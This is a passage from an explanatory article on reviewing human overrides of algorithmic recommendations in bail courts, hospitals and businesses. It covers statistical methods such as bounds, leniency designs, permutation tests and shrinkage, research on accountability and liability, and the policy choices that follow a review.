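|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 8% to 25% | 13.4% to 15.4% |
| 3 | 5% to 33% | 13.1% to 16.4% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 12.5% to 24.3% |

With a limit of 2, the judges did worse whatever the exact figure, but with a limit of 3 they could have done better or worse. The conclusion changes at about 2.4, which is also the ratio of the odds at 28% to the odds at 14%. So for the judges to have done better, their private information would have to separate safe from risky defendants about as sharply as the algorithm's recommendation does among the people they released. Many readers will doubt that it does, but the reviewer can leave that judgment to them.

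*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses the same kind of limit but applies it separately to each group of cases with the same recorded data, which is more precise than treating the 7,040 as one group. The paper derives bounds on a predictor's average loss in its worst cases, such as the worst 5%, and proves that these bounds are as narrow as the data and the limit allow. The limit has to come from knowledge of the field or from extra outcomes, because the original records can't show whether it is right.

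Some hidden outcomes are in another organisation's records. For example, a patient whom a doctor sent home may have been treated at another hospital. Mansouri gives priority to looking up the outcomes that would remove the most uncertainty for their cost. In tests on loans whose repayment was known, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then recovered about 16% of the hidden ones. Choosing which to recover by this rule removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when choosing at random.

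Random recovery did so badly partly because the calculation doesn't use the recovered cases to estimate the others. The court's 200 random cases were useful because they represented the other 760. A reviewer who wants to extrapolate should sample at random, and one who only wants narrower bounds should choose the most informative cases. Neither approach can show how a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved if released, because no record of that exists.

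Chance assignment of judges can also narrow the range. Suppose the court assigns cases by rota, and one very lenient judge released 99% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing. Of those she released, 14.2% committed misconduct. If she had released the other 1% too, the rate for the whole group would have been between 14.1% and 15.1%, depending on how they behaved. If her defendants resemble everyone else's, the algorithm's overall rate is between 14.2% and 15.2%, below the judges' 15.9%. This calculation ignores chance variation in her cases, but it doesn't require fitting a line across judges.

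In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) calculated more general bounds of this kind from nearly 600,000 bail cases in New York City. They found that if the city released everyone, the additional people released would probably have a higher misconduct rate than those whom judges already released. One would expect this if judges detain people for being risky. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the fitted line implied the opposite, which is another reason to be wary of their comparison with random release.

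The same New York data were useless for evaluating a different policy without further assumptions. Kolesár and colleagues asked what would happen if the strictest 90% of judges had to release as many people as the most lenient 10%. The strict judges might release people whom no judge had ever released, and nobody knows how those people would behave. To get informative bounds, the researchers had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree, using data from panels of judges who decide the same cases. An algorithm that releases everyone below a cut-off is more like the first policy, because the reviewer knows exactly whom it would release.

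### When researchers see what the judge saw

A reviewer can also compare detained defendants with released ones who have similar records, assuming that people with the same recorded facts would behave alike if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that this assumption allows an estimate when comparing the accuracy and fairness of algorithms, whereas the data provide only bounds if nothing limits how judges choose whom to release. The estimate can still be badly wrong if judges acted on information missing from the records.

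This assumption is more plausible when the records contain everything the judge knew. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyse 9,855 first arrests from a trial in four Utah counties. Only some judges' files in the trial included the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score also used in Dane County. The judges made their first decision without a hearing, from documents that included the charges and a police officer's description of the arrest. The researchers obtained the same documents and used a language model to help adjust for the text of the descriptions.

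The Utah judges were much harsher than the algorithm. In 46% of all cases in which they had its recommendation, they required cash bail although it recommended release without bail. A review in Utah would mostly examine harsh overrides, whereas the judge in Dane County more often overrode the algorithm to be more lenient.

Imai and colleagues also argue that knowing what a person would do if released isn't enough. They distinguish four kinds of defendant: those who would offend with or without cash bail, those who wouldn't offend in either case, those whom cash bail would prevent from offending, and a few whom it would cause to offend.

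In the invented court, suppose that over two years 16% of the 200 randomly released people committed misconduct, as did 12% of the 760 who were initially kept in jail, many of whom got out before the two years ended. Detention would then have prevented misconduct by only about 4% of the people detained. A court deciding whether harsh overrides are justified needs this figure, which is much smaller than the 16% used to judge predictions.

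Bounds like those Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated for the Dane County algorithm tend to be narrow when judges mostly agree with the algorithm, because few outcomes are then in dispute. Newer methods can narrow such bounds. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) presents one for the effects of algorithmic assistance. In tests on partly simulated bail data, its bounds were consistently tighter than an earlier method's and always contained the true value.

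### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on whether the organisation can see the outcome after both decisions, and on whether it can safely experiment:

| Method | Where it fits | What it assumes | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | Sales and weather forecasts, some probation decisions | The outcome is visible after either decision, and the decision doesn't change it | More outcomes are missing after one decision than the other |
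| Random blocking | Prices and other decisions where mistakes are cheap | Blocking one override doesn't affect other cases or how staff behave | Staff propose different overrides once the trial starts |
| Chance assignment to decision-makers | Courts and offices that assign cases by rota | People get similar cases and affect outcomes only through the decision under review | The cases differ in age, record or charge before anyone decides |
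| Bounds | Hidden outcomes and no possible trial | Nothing, or a stated limit on how much hidden cases differ | Outcomes recovered later fall outside the limit |
| Blinded re-examination | Rare or grave decisions with good files | The file contains what mattered, and experts can judge it | Experts disagree, or do badly on test cases with known outcomes |

Direct scoring is best when its assumptions hold, because it is simple and uses every case. It can mislead if reviewers score only the cases with known outcomes. Doctors order tests for patients who already worry them, so patients with test results aren't typical. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart), cites evidence that evaluating a model only on patients with known results can substantially distort estimates of its performance.

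Randomly blocking overrides requires the fewest assumptions about private information, but it can still fail if one case affects another. Zalando's researchers recognised this problem and randomised groups of similar products. The reviewer should also check that the blocked decisions stayed blocked. If judges found a reason to detain the released defendants again a week later, the reviewer would learn little from the trial about the effects of release.

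Chance assignment needs more checking. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains how to use it when decision-makers differ in leniency. A court's rota often makes assignment random only among judges working at the same time, so the reviewer must compare judges within the same court and period. The method also requires that judges affect the outcome only through the release decision, which isn't the case if, for example, lenient judges also order more drug treatment.

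*How Eviction Court Governs*, a 2026 study of Philadelphia's eviction court, shows that comparing only similar cases can exclude most of the data. Grouping hearings more narrowly made the judges' cases more alike, but one version left only 28.6% of eligible cases usable, with about three judges in each group. Even then, the cases were only moderately well matched, and the paper includes a caution against treating their assignment to judges as random.

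Many studies that use chance assignment assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. Two equally lenient judges should then have the same results, so a difference suggests that something is wrong. In a review of overrides that tests skill, that difference may be the finding, because one judge may predict better than the other. The assumption of identical rankings can be far from true. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an estimate by Chan and colleagues that differences in skill account for about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency.

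An impossible estimate also shows that at least one assumption is false. For example, a reviewer could use differences in leniency to estimate what share of the defendants whom only lenient judges would release are women, and get −10% or 120%. This test probably catches only gross failures. A less formal check is whether the judges who are lenient towards young defendants are also lenient towards older ones.

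When the outcome never happened and no comparison group exists, the last resort is to have experts re-examine the case. If doctors stop treating a patient after a cardiac arrest, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses the usual accuracy measures for cases whose outcomes are certain and experts' guesses for the rest. A reviewer can test such guesses by having the same experts assess cases whose known outcomes are hidden from them. If they expect 15% of those patients to recover and 30% did, their guesses about the other patients need correction too.

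An organisation can combine methods. The invented court could score its lenient overrides directly, release a random sample of the people detained by harsh overrides, and put bounds on the outcomes for defendants whom judges exempted. If two methods produce opposite results for the same cases, the reviewer should look for a false assumption instead of averaging them.

### Testing whether people know something the algorithm doesn't

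A reviewer may also want to know whether the staff have any useful private information. The reviewer can check this with the *permutation test* that Alur and colleagues used in their study of gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard risk score for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which a physician can ask about.

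The test works as follows:

1. Pair patients who are identical, or nearly so, on the nine facts.
2. Count the physicians' mistakes in the real data. A mistake is admitting a patient who turned out not to need it or discharging one who did.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' admit-or-discharge decisions, and count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and see how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

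If the physicians know nothing useful beyond the nine facts, swapping their admission decisions between two look-alike patients should work about as well as the decisions they actually made.

The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. In a version of the analysis with 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair made no difference to the number of mistakes in 956 pairs. In the other 44, the physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one needed admission. They had admitted the right patient in 42 of those pairs. None of the 1,000 randomly swapped versions of the data had as few mistakes as the real decisions.

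In each of the 42 pairs, swapping adds one needless admission and one wrongful discharge, so it makes things worse under any sensible weighting of the two mistakes. An organisation can therefore use this result without agreeing on the weights.

The physicians' decisions may have affected the recorded outcomes, which would weaken the test. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return to hospital after being sent home. Some admitted patients may have had the procedure even though their bleeding would have stopped without it, which would make the decisions to admit look more accurate than they were. Alur and colleagues point out that specialists, not the emergency physicians, decided on procedures, and that readmissions should reveal many of the patients wrongly sent home. These points reduce the problem but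 may not remove it.

### Why passing the test isn't enough

The physicians had extra information, but their decisions were no better overall than simple rules based on the score:

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Right decisions | Share admitted among those who needed it | Share discharged among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choices | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
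| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Much of the score's apparent advantage comes from admitting fewer patients. If a hospital used the score but admitted 86% of patients, as the physicians did, it would be right about 55% of the time, the same as the physicians. (This figure assumes that it admits everyone with a score above 1 and a random three quarters of those with a score of exactly 1.)

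Even so, people who have more information than the score uses should beat it at the same admission rate, and these physicians only matched it. Other mistakes presumably offset the gain from their private information, such as weighing the recorded facts less consistently than the score does.

The permutation test can't detect such losses, because it only swaps decisions between patients who look alike. Suppose a physician needlessly admits every young patient with a low score. Any two of these patients who are paired were both admitted, so swapping their decisions changes nothing, however often she makes the mistake. She could pass the test because of a few good decisions about blood thinners, despite hundreds of needless admissions.

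The test also covered all admissions and discharges, not only overrides. A reviewer could adapt it by pairing cases with the same score and recommendation and swapping the override decisions within each pair. This would show whether staff choose their overrides better than chance, but the overrides could still do more harm than good if the wrong ones do enough damage. The reviewer would also need outcomes for both cases in each pair, which rules out testing most harsh overrides in bail courts this way.

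People may know something useful even if they fail the test. With only 100 pairs of bleeding patients, swapping mattered in just six, and the result missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.061). If a score uses hundreds of facts, there may be almost no patients who look alike. One solution is to pair patients by the algorithm's prediction instead, which tests whether staff add anything to that particular algorithm.

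### Estimating how well each person does

A raw ranking of judges puts too many people with few cases at the top and bottom, because luck affects their results most. *Shrinkage* corrects for this by pulling each person's score towards the average, and pulling hardest when there is little evidence:

adjusted score = average + w × (own score − average)

w = true variance / (true variance + chance variance)

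The true variance measures how much judges really differ, and the chance variance measures how much one judge's score would vary through luck. A reviewer can estimate the true variance by subtracting the average chance variance from the variance of the raw scores. If the raw scores have a variance of 100 and luck alone would produce 75, the estimated true variance is 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

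Return to the invented court, where 72% of the people released by lenient overrides had no misconduct, and suppose judges really differ by this amount:

| | Lenient overrides | Without misconduct | w | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20 | 90% | 0.20 | 75.6% |
| Judge B | 200 | 80% | 0.71 | 77.7% |

Judge A has the better raw score, but Judge B has the better adjusted one. With only 20 cases, A's extra 18 points above the average are mostly what luck would produce. (These scores also depend on how cautious each judge is, so a review of predictive skill should apply shrinkage to a measure that holds the release rate fixed, such as ΔM.)

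Shrinkage makes the scores more accurate on average but can't make up for missing cases. Judge A's true score could plausibly be from about 67% to 84%, and B's from 72% to 83%, so the court can't tell which is better. Shrinkage can also be unfair to an excellent judge who has heard few cases. If night-shift judges see a different mix of defendants, the reviewer should pull their scores towards the night-shift average instead of the whole court's.

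A reviewer can estimate the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm by calculating each judge's probability of doing worse and averaging the probabilities. This is better than counting the judges whose adjusted scores are worse, because shrinkage bunches those scores too closely around the average. If a judge's adjusted ΔM is +1 point, with a standard error of 2 points, she has about a 69% chance of being worse than the algorithm and adds 0.69 to the count. The 90% that Angelova and colleagues reported comes from a correction of this kind.

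## How review changes later decisions, and what to do with its findings

A review can change decisions before it produces any findings, because judges who know that someone will examine their overrides may decide differently. After the review, the court has to choose what to do about the findings.

### When being answerable helps

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that it nearly always influences decisions but doesn't always improve them. According to Hall (2015), a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock found that it can weaken some biases and strengthen others. Accountability helps most when people know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves, but don't know what their audience wants to hear.

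*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested why the audience matters by asking 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to defend their views to another participant whose own views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and others did so afterwards.

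In the experiment, people moved towards their audience's views when they knew what those were. When they didn't know and had not yet taken a position, they considered more sides of the question. Once they had taken a position, they mostly looked for reasons to defend it. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people who considered more sides were more accurate.

If the same happens with overrides, a physician who writes her reason after making up her mind will mostly defend her choice. Asking her for the best evidence against it before she confirms might help more. The audience's views are also hard to keep unknown. If a hospital's first review concludes that overrides do harm, physicians can guess what the reviewers hope to find in the second, and may override less even when a patient is a real exception.

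An organisation also has to choose whether people should answer for their results or for how they reached a decision. Older laboratory studies favoured the second, but most lasted a single session and used stable tasks in which good methods reliably worked. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone had the same training. The researchers randomly assigned people to be judged on their accuracy, on the effort and reasoning behind their forecasts, or on both equally. The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast, here on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2:

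| Forecasters answered for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

In a separate comparison, forecasters who were held accountable for their results scored 0.282, while those who were not held accountable for anything scored 0.411. This gap is harder to interpret because the second group also received no feedback and the two groups were not well matched.

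People judged on their process wrote explanations that were more useful to other forecasters. Chang and colleagues had instead expected them to play safe by following standard advice, which gives them an excuse if the forecast is wrong.

A company can reasonably hold sales planners accountable for results because it sees how every forecast turned out. But a court can see a bail judge's mistake only when she releases someone. A judge held accountable for each visible mistake would protect herself by jailing more people. The court could instead ask judges to explain their reasoning in individual cases and evaluate results only across many cases, with estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

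Experiments with faulty machines give mixed results on whether accountability helps the people using them. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes only if they weren't accountable for their performance. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which stressing that the final decision was the user's own didn't help, but showing several ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did.

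### When only departures need a reason

When staff must justify only their overrides, following a wrong recommendation can become the safe choice as well as the easy one. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that the recommendation is wrong. A wrong override would cost her B in blame, following a wrong recommendation would cost her b, and writing a justification costs her e in effort. Overriding is better for her only if

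p > (B + e) / (B + b)

If B is 10, b is 2 and e is 1, she must be about 92% sure that the recommendation is wrong before she overrides it. If the two mistakes do equal harm, her organisation would want her to override whenever she is more than 50% sure. Her own threshold would also be 50% if both mistakes brought equal blame and both decisions needed a justification.

Some extra effort to override may still be useful, because an official who is right only 60% of the time when she feels 90% sure should override only when she feels more than 50% sure. But the effort can also discourage good corrections, as it did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

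### Shared blame in Kentucky

The best evidence that recommendations change decisions even when they add no information comes from Kentucky. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies about 131,000 bail cases from 2011 to 2013. Judges could already learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that they not require money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but the risk calculation stayed the same. Judges could still require money by giving a reason over the phone, even one as short as "flight risk".

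Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, relative to the change among high-risk defendants, for whom it made no recommendation.

Albright also compared defendants with a risk score of 13, the highest moderate score, and those with 14, the lowest high score. Before the law, defendants with a score of 13 were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because of the different labels. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the 16% rate at which defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail.

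However, the law also made judges consider the risk level, which they seem to have done in only about 80% of cases before. Allowing for this gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points, from 66%, for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and judges hardly needed an algorithm to recognise these people as low-risk.

Albright thinks the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judges. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that some of the blame may go to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. Suppose a judge weighs the downside of jailing someone at 1 and the blame for a release that goes wrong at 5. She releases people whose risk of misconduct is below 20%. If the recommendation halves the blame, she releases people whose risk is below 40%, although her view of each person's risk is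 unchanged.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or to avoid having to give a reason. The data cover less than three months before the law. The study also measures judges' decisions, not whether they released the right people.

A recommendation to detain should have the opposite effect, because a judge who rejects it takes the blame alone if something goes wrong. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone. Critics objected that the bail did not match the risk assessment. But blame is not the only influence, because the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode recommendations to detain much more often than recommendations to release.

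### Doctors before mock jurors

Doctors may also worry about being sued. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each read about a doctor who chose a dose of chemotherapy after an AI system recommended one. The dose always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants:

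| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

A doctor who overrode a recommendation for the standard dose got the lowest rating in every group, but she had also given an unusual treatment. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it (5.77 against 4.55), and the difference was the same for the unusual dose. In 2023, both differences among US adults were 0.42 points, so agreeing with the AI still protected a doctor, but only about a third as much.

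German physicians also rated doctors more favourably for following the AI. Their views matter because German courts usually rely on court-appointed medical experts. But participants in these experiments gave ratings rather than verdicts, and real jurors would hear experts from both sides. Every override in the experiments ended badly. When an override saves a patient, nobody sues, so the doctor gets no credit for it in court.

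Jurors may judge a doctor's mistake differently if they know how often the AI errs. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes a study in which mock jurors judged a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, half sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Measuring its software's errors may therefore also help a hospital defend its doctors' decisions.

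### Responding to a bad finding

If a review finds that overrides do more harm than good, the organisation should first find out why, because the possible responses correct different problems.

Feedback and training are inexpensive and preserve discretion. They are most promising when the review finds a specific mistake, such as a judge giving too much weight to out-of-state addresses. But Kluger and DeNisi describe feedback that made performance worse as well as feedback that improved it, and the pharmaceutical company's managers kept bad forecasting habits even though they saw the sales figures every month. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which people kept deferring to automated systems even after training and instructions to check them.

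Limiting overrides to certain types of case makes sense if people do well only with those, as the car-parts merchants did with newer products. The reviewer should confirm the pattern in new data, because anyone who checks enough categories will find one that looks good by luck. Staff may also start describing ordinary cases as the permitted type.

A court could instead let only judges with a proven record override. Judges' skill was fairly stable over time in the mid-Atlantic city, but identifying the best judges takes many cases, and new judges would have no way to build a record. Where outcomes can be observed whichever decision is made, new staff could build one by recording the overrides they would have made, without putting them into effect.

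Screening tries to separate good overrides from bad ones in advance, as Zalando did with its sales forecasts. Suppose 45 of 100 overrides are right, and both kinds of mistake cost the same (the figures are invented). The software flags the 50 that look worst, of which 12 are right:

| Policy | Right overrides kept | Wrong overrides kept | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 45 | 55 | −10 |
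| Block flagged overrides | 33 | 17 | +16 |
| Second person decides flagged overrides | 43 | 23 | +20 |

In the last row, the second person approves 10 of the 12 right overrides and 6 of the 38 wrong ones. This corrects some of the broken-leg cases that the software would misjudge, but it takes time. It improves on blocking only if most of the approved overrides are right.

If the better decision-makers rely on the same kind of private information, the organisation can record it for everyone and add it to the algorithm. This may also help in cases nobody would have overridden. The information must still predict the outcome when less skilled people enter it. Some of it may be unfair to use, such as a clue that mostly reflects a defendant's race. If the review finds that people disagree only with the threshold, the organisation can change it instead.

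Removing discretion avoids the average loss from overrides and leads to similar decisions in similar cases. But it also prevents every good override, and it may be illegal. Staff who can't override may enter false information to get the result they want, as Cohen and colleagues feared probation officers would.

An organisation should test its chosen response before applying it to everyone. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) recommends phased, carefully controlled trials of accountability systems. A court could restrict overrides for a random half of its judges, or a company could block them for half of its products.

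### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that governments rely on overrides without good evidence that they work. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by computer, while others tell officials to use discretion or require "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

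The policies also create what Green calls "a false sense of security". An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. If she doesn't, she gets the blame instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that sold it.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, so a score that never changes a sentence is pointless.

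Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned and that it improves their decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

This is a sensible answer to policies that only require a person to be present, but Green's reading of the evidence now looks somewhat too pessimistic. The judge in Dane County probably did better than the algorithm at its existing threshold, and the social workers in Colorado may have added something to theirs. In practice, an agency also can't show how well its staff override a new tool before they have used it. A pilot could provide the first evidence, and regular accountability reviews could provide the rest. Human decisions made without an algorithm should meet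 the same standard, since an agency that rejects an algorithm may go back to decisions that nobody has tested either.

### Keeping overrides that lower accuracy

An organisation may still have good reason to keep overrides that do harm on average, because they can limit the damage when the software fails. They seem to have done so when Allegheny County's child welfare tool displayed wrong scores. It might be enough to let staff report a fault or stop the software, and automatic checks could catch some faults, such as records misread as zeros. But someone would still have to notice the other faults, and Green cites a warning that automation can weaken the skills people need for the work it leaves to them.

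People may also have a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. This right may not require letting officials override every recommendation. A person could instead hear appeals, which would leave most recommendations unchanged. Green objects that appeals are slow and come after the harm, and that many people don't know how to make one.

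A third reason is legitimacy. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones. Someone facing jail may reasonably want a judge who can listen and respond to circumstances the algorithm leaves out. The reply is that this trust is partly mistaken if people assume the judge makes fewer errors.

A review can estimate how much accuracy is lost to overrides, but it can't determine how much loss is acceptable for the sake of legitimacy. In the invented court with 10,000 defendants, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was about 1.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate, so about 120 more people missed court or were arrested. If the court publishes that figure and the public still prefers judges to have the final say, keeping the overrides is a reasonable choice.
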